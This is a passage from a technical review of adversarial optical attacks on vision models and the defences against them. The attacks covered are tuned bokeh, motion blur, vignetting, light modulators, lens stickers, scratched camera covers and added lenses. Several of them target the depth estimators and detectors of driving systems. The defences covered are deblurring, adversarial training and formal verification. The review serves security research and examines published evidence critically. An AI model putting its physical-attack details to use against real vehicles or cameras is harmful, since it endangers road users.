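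### Two numbers set all the blur

With a fixed scene, a photographer can change the aperture, the focal length and the focus distance. Rearranging the formula for the circle of confusion shows how little freedom these settings give. A point at distance D has a disk of width

$$c(D) = K\left|1 - \frac{P}{D}\right|, \qquad K = \frac{A f}{P - f}$$

where A is the aperture diameter, f the focal length and P the distance of the focal plane. K is the width that the disk approaches for very distant points. The three settings therefore reduce to two numbers, K and P, which determine the blur at every distance. For the 50 mm lens at f/1.8, focused at 2 m, K is 0.71 mm. A point at 4 m must then have a disk half that wide, and the attacker can't blur one patch of a wall more than another patch at the same distance.

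The subject of a bokeh photograph also has to stay sharp, which fixes P at the subject's distance. The photographer can then change only K, which makes the whole background more or less blurred. Adjusting the aperture or the focal length changes K, but a different focal length also changes how much of the scene fits in the picture.

Even a lens with 20 aperture settings and 50 distinguishable focus distances has only 1,000 combinations, so an attacker could try them all without computing a gradient.

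Real lenses are more complicated than this formula. *Learning to Autofocus* (2020) calls the thin-lens model a significant simplification and notes that refocusing a lens slightly changes its field of view. According to *Realistic Compound-Lens Defocus Blur Synthesis* (2026), disk-shaped and Gaussian kernels don't reproduce the characteristics of particular lenses. Many programs also apply blur to finished colour values, whereas a lens blurs the light before the camera processes it. These complications make real blur harder to predict, but they don't give the attacker more settings to tune.

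### A moving camera in a simulator

Guo and colleagues made a version of ABBA, their motion-blur attack, that is closer to what a real camera can produce. The usual version tunes how much of the exposure the object spends at each position, which nobody can control in a real scene. The physical version gives every position equal weight and moves the object and background together. It tunes only how far the picture shifts horizontally and vertically, which a moving camera can produce.

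Converting the shift into a camera movement requires the object's distance. If the camera moves sideways by t, a point at distance D shifts in the picture by

$$s = \frac{F\,t}{D}$$

where F is the focal length measured in pixels. For the 50 mm lens and the 299-pixel pictures that Inception v3 takes, F is about 415. Moving the camera by 10 cm shifts a car 5 m away by about 8 pixels, but a house 20 m away by only 2. When software shifts the whole picture, both move by the same amount.

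The team tested the attack in AirSim, a simulator with realistic street scenes, in a neighbourhood with 70 cars. For each car, they chose a view that a network such as Inception v3 classified correctly. They computed a blurred picture and the matching camera movement, then moved the simulated camera along a straight line and averaged the pictures it took on the way. The table gives the success rates for the computed pictures and the averaged ones. All the attacks used Inception v3 as the source, and all four networks date from 2015 or 2016.

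| | Inception v3 | Inception v4 | Inception-ResNet v2 | Xception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur computed from one picture | 97.6% | 87.8% | 82.9% | 90.2% |
| Blur from the moving camera | 85.3% | 9.7% | 14.6% | 11.0% |

Moving the camera lowers the attack's success rate by 12 points on Inception v3 and by 68 to 79 points on the other networks. Guo and colleagues conclude that real motion blur that easily fools one network might exist, but that it does not easily fool others. Even the low success rates on the other networks may include cars that those networks would have misclassified without blur.

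The high transfer of the computed pictures is odd, because on ordinary photographs, ABBA examples made on Inception v3 fooled the same three networks only about 30% of the time. A flaw in the computed pictures that affects every network is a likelier cause than the simulated cars being easier to misclassify, since easier cars would not explain why transfer drops sharply when the camera moves. One possible flaw is that software that shifts a photograph has no image content for the strip at the edge, whereas a moving camera records more of the street. Guo and colleagues did not test for such a flaw.

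The percentages also don't fit a test with one attempt per car, because seven of the eight match no whole number of cars out of 70. All eight are within a tenth of a percentage point of a whole number out of 82, so the team may have photographed some cars more than once.

More importantly, Guo and colleagues do not report how often Inception v3 fails when the camera moves equally far in a random direction, so an unknown share of the 85.3% is due to ordinary motion blur. The other three networks classified most of the same pictures correctly, which suggests that the blur did not simply make the cars unrecognisable.

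Some camera movements that work in a simulator would be difficult on a street. ABBA usually limits the shift to 40% of the picture's width. To shift a car 5 m away by that much, a camera with the 50 mm lens would have to travel 1.4 m during one exposure, or at about 155 km/h with a shutter speed of 1/30 of a second. For a cup half a metre away, the same shift takes only 14 cm of movement, which is possible by hand with a longer exposure.

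Guo and colleagues tested motion blur on a real cup, using a mobile phone. They took a sharp photograph, computed the direction and distance of a movement intended to fool Inception v3, and took a second photograph while moving the phone in that direction. They ignored the cup's distance from the phone and adjusted the length of the movement by trial and error. Inception v3 misclassified both the computed picture and the real one. The supplement shows four more examples but gives no success rate, number of failed attempts or comparison with other directions. The trial therefore shows that motion blur from a real phone can fool this network, but not that the computed direction was responsible.

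### Classifiers behind altered optics

Other attacks on classifiers have altered the light before it reached the sensor. In the strongest physical result, Kim and colleagues used a light modulator to fool ResNet50 and VGG16 on all ten real objects they tried. Their attacker takes over the computer that controls the modulator, without touching the camera. This limits the threat to systems that already contain a modulator, such as some equipment for biomedical imaging, holography and optical encryption.

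The attacker must also know the scene in advance, because Kim and colleagues computed a separate pattern for each object. In simulation, patterns made on ResNet50 barely transferred to other models, lowering VGG16's accuracy from 0.840 to 0.792 and MobileNetV3's from 0.860 to 0.840. *Black box phase-based adversarial attacks on image classifiers* (2025) describes an attack that tests changes to regions of the pattern instead of using gradients. Its average success rate ranged from 32% to 63%, depending on the size, shape, number and strength of the regions, and the researchers also tested it on a physical setup.

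An attack that uses a fixed object on the lens has to work for scenes the attacker has not seen. Li, Schmidt and Kolter did this in 2019 with a camera sticker, a translucent printed pattern that alters every picture in the same way and causes an image classifier to make mistakes. According to *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth*, later researchers used the same idea against object detectors. The sticker is always visible on the lens, so a routine inspection could reveal it. ADVFilter, by Zhang and Wang, places a specially designed filter in the light's path, and the same filter has to work across different inputs.

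### Scratches, extra lenses and sound

Most of the recent attacks on camera optics target driving systems, especially networks that estimate distance from a single picture. These attacks succeed when the system outputs a wrong distance or fails to detect a vehicle, so their results can't be compared directly with a classifier's error rate.

*Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (June 2026) has the most thorough physical test. The researchers first tuned scratches on 892 recorded driving frames, using three depth estimators and three detectors that locate vehicles in three dimensions. The tuned scratches had a much larger effect than random ones. At night, for example, they made the depth estimator md4all place vehicles 32.4% closer, versus 3.3% for random scratches. On new scenes and vehicles seen from similar positions, the attack kept 24% to 92% of its effect, depending on the network and the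 conditions. The detectors were less affected, with average shifts of at most 8.5%.

For the physical test, the team mounted two cameras one above the other behind transparent covers and scratched only one cover. They had no independent measurement of distance outdoors, so they compared the networks' estimates from the two cameras.

- With a parked vehicle, the detector's estimate shifted by up to 10.7% by day and 16.9% at night, but only when the light came from certain angles.
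- With an approaching vehicle, the effect was strongest at around 20 m. In the largest daytime case, md4all placed a vehicle at about 26 m when the clean camera gave 20 m.
- With the vehicle's lights switched off at night, the average shift was 0.1% for md4all and 1.6% for the detector, so the scratched cover had little effect without a bright light.
- With a scratch on one side of a stereo camera, the system reported a surface about 2 m away where the real one was 21 m away.

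Small differences between the cameras explain part of the night-time results. With two clean covers, the estimates differed by 3.3% for md4all and 5.7% for the detector. The largest shifts are much larger than this, so the scratches clearly affected real pictures.

An added lens misleads a depth estimator mainly by changing the apparent size of objects. If a car looks 1.3 times as large, a network that relies on size will place it 23% closer. *Optical Lens Attack on Deep Learning Based Monocular Depth Estimation* (2024) places the lens over either the whole view or part of it. With partial coverage, the two areas have different focal lengths, so the camera can't focus both at once. Autofocus may sharpen either area and blur the other. *Optical Lens Attack on Monocular Depth Estimation for Autonomous Driving* therefore searches for settings that produce the intended distance error with less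 blur. The scratched-lens paper quotes a 2.7 m shift in estimated distance for the added lens in physical tests, and reports shifts of 4.7 m by day and 7.0 m at night for its own attack. It presents this as a rough comparison because the setups differ.

An earlier study, Poltergeist, showed that sound can also cause motion blur by interfering with a camera's image stabiliser. In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether combining a camera with radar protects a driving system. They simulated this blur and the added lens on recorded front-camera images, without tuning the effects to each system or reproducing them physically, and tested two object detectors and three depth estimators. The table gives results for four of the five systems at the strongest setting of each effect. Higher detection scores and lower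 depth errors are better.

| System and measure | No attack | Added lens | Vertical motion blur | Gaussian blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RADIANT, detection score | 0.363 | 0.270 | 0.272 | 0.272 |
| CRN, detection score | 0.473 | 0.366 | 0.354 | 0.353 |
| Cam&mmWave, depth error | 2.04 | 7.74 | 10.42 | 10.53 |
| DORN, depth error | 2.38 | 4.20 | 10.33 | 4.68 |

Radar did not prevent large errors. Zhou and colleagues explain that these systems rely mostly on the camera and use the sparser radar measurements as a supplement. Removing 70% of the radar points raised DORN's error by only about 2%, whereas vertical motion blur more than quadrupled it.

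Ordinary Gaussian blur harmed three of the four systems about as much as the imitated attacks did, or more. The table therefore measures sensitivity to strong blur more than the danger of any particular attack. Both detectors lost about a quarter of their score under every effect, probably because Zhou and colleagues altered only the front camera's images, so the detectors could still find objects in the other cameras' images.

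Distance errors of this kind could also change a phone's computed bokeh, because the phone calculates blur from distance. The change would be small for distant objects. With the focus at 2 m, mistaking 20 m for 26 m widens the blur disk by less than 3%, while mistaking 4 m for 5.2 m, an equal relative error, widens it by 23%.

### No physical test of tuned defocus

No published study appears to have tuned a real camera's defocus to fool a classifier. The nearest evidence comes from Kim and colleagues, who tested ordinary defocus as a comparison. That blur was mild and untuned, and it caused one error across two networks and ten objects. Ten objects are too few to show that such errors are rare. Even with no errors in ten attempts, the true error rate could be as high as 26% at the 95% confidence level.

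*Comparative study and enhancement of Camera Tampering Detection algorithms* (2016) lists deliberate defocusing as a common form of interference with surveillance cameras, along with covering or moving them. Heavy defocus hides the scene from people too, so it does not produce an adversarial example.

A first test could use the pairs of sharp and wide-aperture photographs in EBB! and RealBokeh. These scenes have no ImageNet labels, so researchers could use a classifier's prediction on the sharp photograph as the reference and count how often the prediction changes on the wide-aperture one. This would measure the effect of ordinary bokeh without rendering errors.

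To test tuned defocus, researchers would need to photograph new scenes at every combination of aperture and focus that keeps the subject recognisable, and find the setting that causes the largest error for each scene. They would then need to photograph each scene again at that setting, because the worst result among many pictures may come from sensor noise or a slight camera movement. Comparing these repeat pictures with others taken at random settings would show how much an attacker gains by choosing the blur.

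## What protects a classifier?

Huang and colleagues didn't test any defence against the final version of AdvBokeh, so most of the evidence comes from the motion-blur attack ABBA and the vignetting attack AVA. A defender can repair each picture before classifying it or train the classifier on harder pictures. Both methods have helped without stopping these attacks. More recently, researchers have tried to prove that a given blur can't change the classifier's answer.

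### Deblurring before classification

A deblurring network learns from pairs of blurred and sharp photographs to turn the first into the second. Guo and colleagues placed two of them, DeblurGAN and its successor DeblurGANv2, in front of the classifiers. They measured the share of the attack's success that each network removed:

$$r = \frac{s - s'}{s}$$

Deblurring images with DeblurGANv2 usually cut the success rate of ordinary motion blur, in which everything moves at constant speed, by more than half at kernel sizes from 15 to 35. It always cut the success rate of ABBA, an adversarial motion blur attack, by a smaller share, and that share shrank as the kernel grew. With the older DeblurGAN, the difference between the two kinds of blur was much smaller.

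The table gives success rates for pictures made on Inception v3. For the "retrained" rows, Guo and colleagues retrained DeblurGANv2 on pictures from ABBA.

| Blur and defence | Inception v3 (source) | Inception v4 | Inception-ResNet v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABBA, no defence | 65.3% | 31.1% | 30.0% |
| ABBA, DeblurGANv2 | 31.4% | 24.2% | 18.4% |
| ABBA, retrained DeblurGANv2 | 22.9% | 22.5% | 16.8% |
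| Constant speed, no defence | 36.4% | 20.8% | 18.5% |
| Constant speed, DeblurGANv2 | 15.2% | 10.0% | 4.7% |
| Constant speed, retrained DeblurGANv2 | 26.4% | 18.1% | 13.7% |

On Inception v3, DeblurGANv2 removes 52% of ABBA's success and 58% of that of constant-speed blur. The gap is wider on Inception v4, at 22% and 52%, probably because DeblurGANv2 was trained on constant-speed blur, while ABBA tunes how long the object spends at each position.

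Retraining reduces ABBA's success further, and Guo and colleagues call this a promising direction. But it makes the network worse at removing ordinary blur. On Inception-ResNet v2, the error rate for constant-speed blur rises from 4.7% to 13.7%, compared with 18.5% without any defence. Ordinary blur is far more common than attacks, so retraining would do most systems more harm than good. Training on both adversarial and ordinary blur might avoid this problem, but Guo and colleagues don't report testing this.

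They also don't report how often deblurring causes errors on sharp photographs, which matters because a defender who can't tell which pictures an attacker has altered has to deblur all of them. The attack was also not designed to get past the defence. DeblurGANv2 is a neural network, so a white-box attacker could include it in the gradient calculation and search for blur that still works after deblurring.

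Defocus is a harder case in one respect, because heavy blur can erase detail completely. In the earlier example, a texture alternating between 120 and 136 became a uniform 128. A deblurring network can't recover the texture from those pixels alone, so it has to infer it from the surroundings, and an error there could mislead the classifier too.

### Correcting the brightness

Vignetting multiplies each pixel by a factor, so a defender who knew the factors could undo it by dividing by them, but in practice the defender has to estimate them from the picture. Tian and colleagues tried Zero-DCE, a network that brightens dark photographs, on pictures from the free-matrix version of AVA. The table shows accuracy on Tiny ImageNet.

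| Classifier | Before the attack | After the attack | After Zero-DCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 66.06% | 19.72% | 29.40% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 57.83% | 4.47% | 12.96% |
| DenseNet121 | 65.33% | 14.60% | 24.81% |
| MobileNetV2 | 49.40% | 0.71% | 10.24% |

Zero-DCE restores 16% to 21% of the lost accuracy. It probably recovers so little because the free matrix can give neighbouring pixels different factors. If two pixels of a plain wall have values of 198 and 202 after the attack, making both 20% brighter gives about 238 and 242. This lightens the wall but doesn't remove the pattern that misleads the classifier.

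Tian and colleagues conclude that AVA withstands vignetting correction. Their experiment doesn't support so broad a claim, because Zero-DCE was not designed to remove vignetting. They cite two methods designed for that purpose but tested neither. Such a method might work against the version of AVA with four numbers, whose darkening follows a smooth physical model, but it would probably leave much of the free matrix's fine pattern in place.

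### Networks trained against pixel noise

Adversarial training is the best-known defence against noise. At each training step, the defender attacks the current classifier and then adjusts its parameters θ to lower the loss on the attacked pictures:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} J(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The inner maximum covers only changes within the norm ball, which excludes even a light blur across a sharp edge. Training therefore never includes such blurred pictures, and the objective doesn't penalize the classifier for getting them wrong.

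Guo and colleagues found little evidence that learning to ignore fine noise protects a network against blur, although such a network may rely more on coarse shapes, which survive blur better. They made adversarial images using the undefended Inception v3 and tested them on nine defended systems, most of them from competitions and papers of 2017 and 2018. The table gives the attack's success rates on some of these systems and, for comparison, on the undefended Inception-ResNet v2.

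| Attack made on Inception v3 | Inception-ResNet v2, undefended | Inception-ResNet v2, noise-trained | Inception v3, noise-trained (two versions) | Denoising network HGD | ResNet-152, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABBA, object and background | 29.7% | 41.2% | 46.6%, 48.7% | 31.0% | 65.6% |
| Plain defocus | 11.1% | 15.0% | 17.5%, 18.3% | 12.9% | 31.1% |
| Noise with momentum (MI-FGSM) | 46.4% | 9.5% | 20.5%, 17.4% | 6.9% | 44.6% |
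| Noise with random resizing (DIM) | 67.8% | 13.0% | 24.2%, 24.3% | 9.7% | 45.1% |
| DIM with gradient smoothing (TIDIM) | 69.2% | 37.4% | 46.9%, 47.1% | 38.3% | 45.8% |

Training Inception-ResNet v2 against noise cuts DIM's success rate from 67.8% to 13.0%, but ABBA's rises from 29.7% to 41.2%. Errors on sharp photographs can't explain much of that rise, because the defended network misclassifies only 3.8% of pictures in which ordinary defocus blurs only the main object.

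Guo and colleagues conclude that defences have concentrated on noise and neglected effects such as motion blur. The comparison with DIM appears to support this strongly, but TIDIM, a noise attack that smooths its gradients to get past these defences, does about as well as ABBA on the noise-trained Inception networks and better on HGD. The networks are therefore weak against well-designed noise too, so ABBA's success on them doesn't show a weakness specific to blur.

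The adversarially trained ResNet-152 is better evidence. Six noise attacks fool it at nearly the same rate, between 44.6% and 45.8%, which suggests that the amount of noise matters more than how the attacker chose it. ABBA fools it 65.6% of the time, about 20 points more than any of them. Adding four blocks that remove noise from the network's internal features lowers ABBA's rate only to 64.6%.

One result in this experiment looks wrong. When ABBA blurs only the background, it fools the noise-trained Inception-ResNet v2 on 1.2% of pictures, while untuned background defocus fools it on 9.2%. Tuned blur should not do so much worse, so an error in the experiment seems more likely than a real effect. If the 1.2% figure is correct, though, noise training offers strong protection against background blur, which would matter for bokeh.

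### Training on blurred pictures

The obvious remedy is to train the classifier on blurred pictures. In their supplement, Guo and colleagues trained one Inception-ResNet v2 on 1.1 million ordinary ImageNet pictures and another on 1.3 million pictures, including 200,000 blurred by ABBA. They tested both networks on the motion-blurred part of ImageNet-C, a standard set of ImageNet photographs with simulated damage. The error rate was 73.0% for the first network and 53.2% for the one trained with blurred pictures.

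That is a large improvement, although the network still got more than half of the pictures wrong. It doesn't show that adversarial blur is better for training than ordinary blur, because Guo and colleagues didn't train a third network on 200,000 pictures with untuned motion blur. It also doesn't show that the network resists ABBA, because the blur in ImageNet-C is not tuned against any classifier and they don't report attacking the retrained network.

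Benchmarks of optical blur in general, such as the lens-aberration tests by Müller and colleagues, have the same limit, because they measure errors under blur that isn't tuned to fool the model. That suits a camera maker worried about ordinary faults. But an attacker looks for the worst case, and a model with a good average score may still do badly there.

In the final version of AdvBokeh, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned IFAN, a network that removes defocus blur, on its original training photographs plus attacked bokeh versions of them. The photographs come from DPDD, a collection made with a Canon camera.

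| Deblurring network | PSNR | SSIM | LPIPS (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFAN | 25.366 | 0.78885 | 0.21739 |
| IFAN fine-tuned on attacked pictures | 25.381 | 0.78887 | 0.21836 |

The improvement Huang and colleagues report is too small to matter. The gain of 0.015 decibels lowers the typical pixel error from 13.75 to 13.72 brightness levels. SSIM barely changes, and LPIPS gets slightly worse. Any extra training could have produced a difference this small, and they do not compare their model with an IFAN fine-tuned for equally long on the original photographs or on naturally rendered bokeh.

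The experiment also doesn't show whether deblurring defends a classifier, because it measures picture quality, not classification. A direct test would run IFAN on the attacked pictures and then classify them with ResNet50. If accuracy rose from 0.046 to near the natural-blur baseline of 0.864, deblurring would be an effective defence, at least until the attacker adapted to it. Training ResNet50 on AdvBokeh pictures would be another useful test, though it would take a lot of computation because each picture requires 50 rounds of attack.

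### Proving that one kind of blur is harmless

Tests can find errors, but they can't rule out errors at settings between the ones tested. A verifier is a program that tries to prove that a network's answer stays the same for every input in a defined set. It calculates the lowest and highest values each layer can produce. If the lowest possible score for the correct label is above the highest possible score for every other label, no input in the set can change the answer.

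Most verifiers assume that every pixel varies independently. *Verifying Structural Robustness of Deep Neural Network* (2026) points out that this doesn't capture coordinated changes to the input, such as filtering. The assumption also makes proofs harder. Suppose a score equals 3a − 2b, where a and b are pixel values between 0 and 1. If they vary independently, the score can be anywhere from −2 to 3. If one blur setting z controls both, so that a = b = z, the score equals z and can't be negative.

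Early work checked blurred pictures one at a time. Square kernels for average blur come only in whole-number sizes, so *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning* (2017) could check every size. A 224-by-224 picture has 223 of them, from 2 by 2 up to 224 by 224. *DeepCert* (2021) proved robustness to haze but only tested individual pictures for blur.

Brückner and Lomuscio (2025), in *Verification of Neural Networks Against Convolutional Perturbations via Parameterised Kernels*, gave proofs for a continuous range of blur. Their kernel K changes gradually from E, which leaves the picture unchanged, to a full blur kernel P:

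$$K(z) = (1-z)\,E + z\,P, \qquad 0 \le z \le z_{max}$$

Convolution is linear, so the blurred picture is

$$I * K(z) = (1-z)\,I + z\,(I * P)$$

The program computes the fully blurred picture I ∗ P once, then adds a layer to the front of the network that takes the number z and outputs the mixed picture. An ordinary verifier can analyse this extended network. Because the network has only one input, the verifier can split the range of z into short intervals and prove each one separately.

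They tested the method on several networks, the largest a ResNet18 with 11.7 million parameters, trained on the small CIFAR-10 pictures. The table shows how many of 50 pictures the verifier proved safe.

| Kernel width | Box blur, strength up to 0.2 | Box blur, up to 0.6 | Box blur, up to 1.0 | Diagonal motion blur (45°), up to 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 pixels | 46 | 43 | 32 | 40 |
| 5 pixels | 46 | 35 | 22 | 26 |
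| 7 pixels | 46 | 38 | 14 | 21 |
| 9 pixels | 46 | 37 | 10 | 17 |

For every other picture, the verifier found a blur setting that causes an error, so no case remained undecided. The blur is also heavy for pictures only 32 pixels wide. At that size, the 50 mm lens in the earlier example would spread a background point over about 0.6 pixels.

A certificate of this kind covers every strength up to the limit, including untested ones. But it applies to only one network, one picture and one kernel P, and it assumes the same blur everywhere, including on the subject. It also doesn't cover a lens going gradually out of focus, because at z = 0.5 the picture is an equal mixture of sharp and fully blurred copies, as in DebsNet, rather than a picture with a smaller blur disk. A certificate for a 9-pixel box therefore doesn't cover a 5-pixel one.

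### Voting over randomly blurred copies

Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee without analysing the network's layers. The system blurs many copies of a picture by random amounts, classifies each copy and returns the most common answer. Gaussian blur suits this method because applying two Gaussian blurs in a row has the same effect as applying one whose variance is the sum of theirs. For example, blurs with standard deviations of 3 and 4 pixels equal one of 5 pixels.

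Suppose the system draws the variance of its random blur from an exponential distribution with mean m, and the attacker has already added Gaussian blur with variance a. The attacker's blur shifts the distribution of the total variance by a, which can multiply the probability of a wrong vote by at most e^(a/m). If the classifier is right on a share p of the copies without the attack, the correct label keeps its majority as long as

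$$a < m \ln\frac{1}{2(1-p)}$$

With m = 10 and p = 0.95, a can be as large as 23, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 4.8 pixels. The system has to estimate p from a limited number of copies, so the guarantee holds with high probability rather than certainty.

Defocus doesn't fit this argument directly. Blurring a disk with another disk produces a rounded hump rather than a larger disk, so the amounts of blur don't simply add up. Even with Gaussian blur, the sum rule holds only if the attacker blurs the whole picture equally, and an attack through the depth map blurs some parts more than others.

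### From one parameter to a depth map

Proofs become much harder with even a few more parameters. In *veriFIRE*, Refaeli, Swisa and colleagues (2026) studied a network that detects new wildfires in infrared pictures taken from an aircraft. A distant fire is almost a single point, which the sensor's optics spread over a 5-by-5-pixel patch. The exact spread varies between sensors because of manufacturing tolerances. The team wanted to prove that the network detects the fire for every allowed combination of four parameters, which describe the blur width, brightness and position within a pixel.

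The manufacturer's blur formula was too complicated for the verifier, so the researchers trained a small network to imitate it and joined that network to the detector. Their results cover 2,011 cases, although their description of the set-up gives 1,698. With a limit of four hours per case, the verifier proved 548 safe, found counterexamples in 212 and ran out of time on 1,251. Successful proofs took more than two hours on average.

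The same team also checked whether making the fire brighter could ever lower the detector's confidence. This property has one parameter, and the verifier settled each of the 2,011 cases within five minutes. The comparison with the blur proofs isn't exact, since only those had to include the second network, which imitates the sensor. Strictly, the blur proofs apply to this imitation and not to the sensor itself. Refaeli and colleagues found that the imitation's error was below the sensor's noise, but they leave a formal check of this to future work.

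Adding pixel noise also makes guarantees rarer. *Verifying Neural Network Robustness with Dual Perturbations* (2026) proved between 156 and 185 cases safe against motion blur with a fixed pattern, depending on the angle. When blur and independent noise could occur together, the number fell to between 53 and 126.

The broadest methods try to cover every possible kernel. Brückner and Lomuscio tested one that lets each pixel take any value between the darkest and the brightest in its neighbourhood, independently of the other pixels. It could not prove any input safe on any of their four benchmarks, even with kernels three pixels wide. Along a sharp black-and-white edge, the allowed images include arbitrary black and white specks, so many of the counterexamples need not look like blur. ABBA's free kernels allow almost as much variation, and their 89.2% attack success rate suggests that the failed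 proofs partly reflect a real weakness of the networks.

A certificate with one parameter for the whole depth map also covers too little when each value can change independently. Even if each of the map's 50,176 values could only move up or down by the full budget, there would be 2^50,176 possible maps, and the certificate would cover only the two in which every value moves the same way. The plain AdvBokeh attack, gda, searches among the maps it doesn't cover.

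The budget is so small that another approach might work. If DebsNet's mixing weights stayed fixed, an ordinary certificate against noise of one brightness level would cover every depth map that gda may use. But the weights also depend on the depth map, so a proof would have to bound how much the renderer's neural network can amplify a change in depth. The proof would also hold only for pictures made with that renderer.
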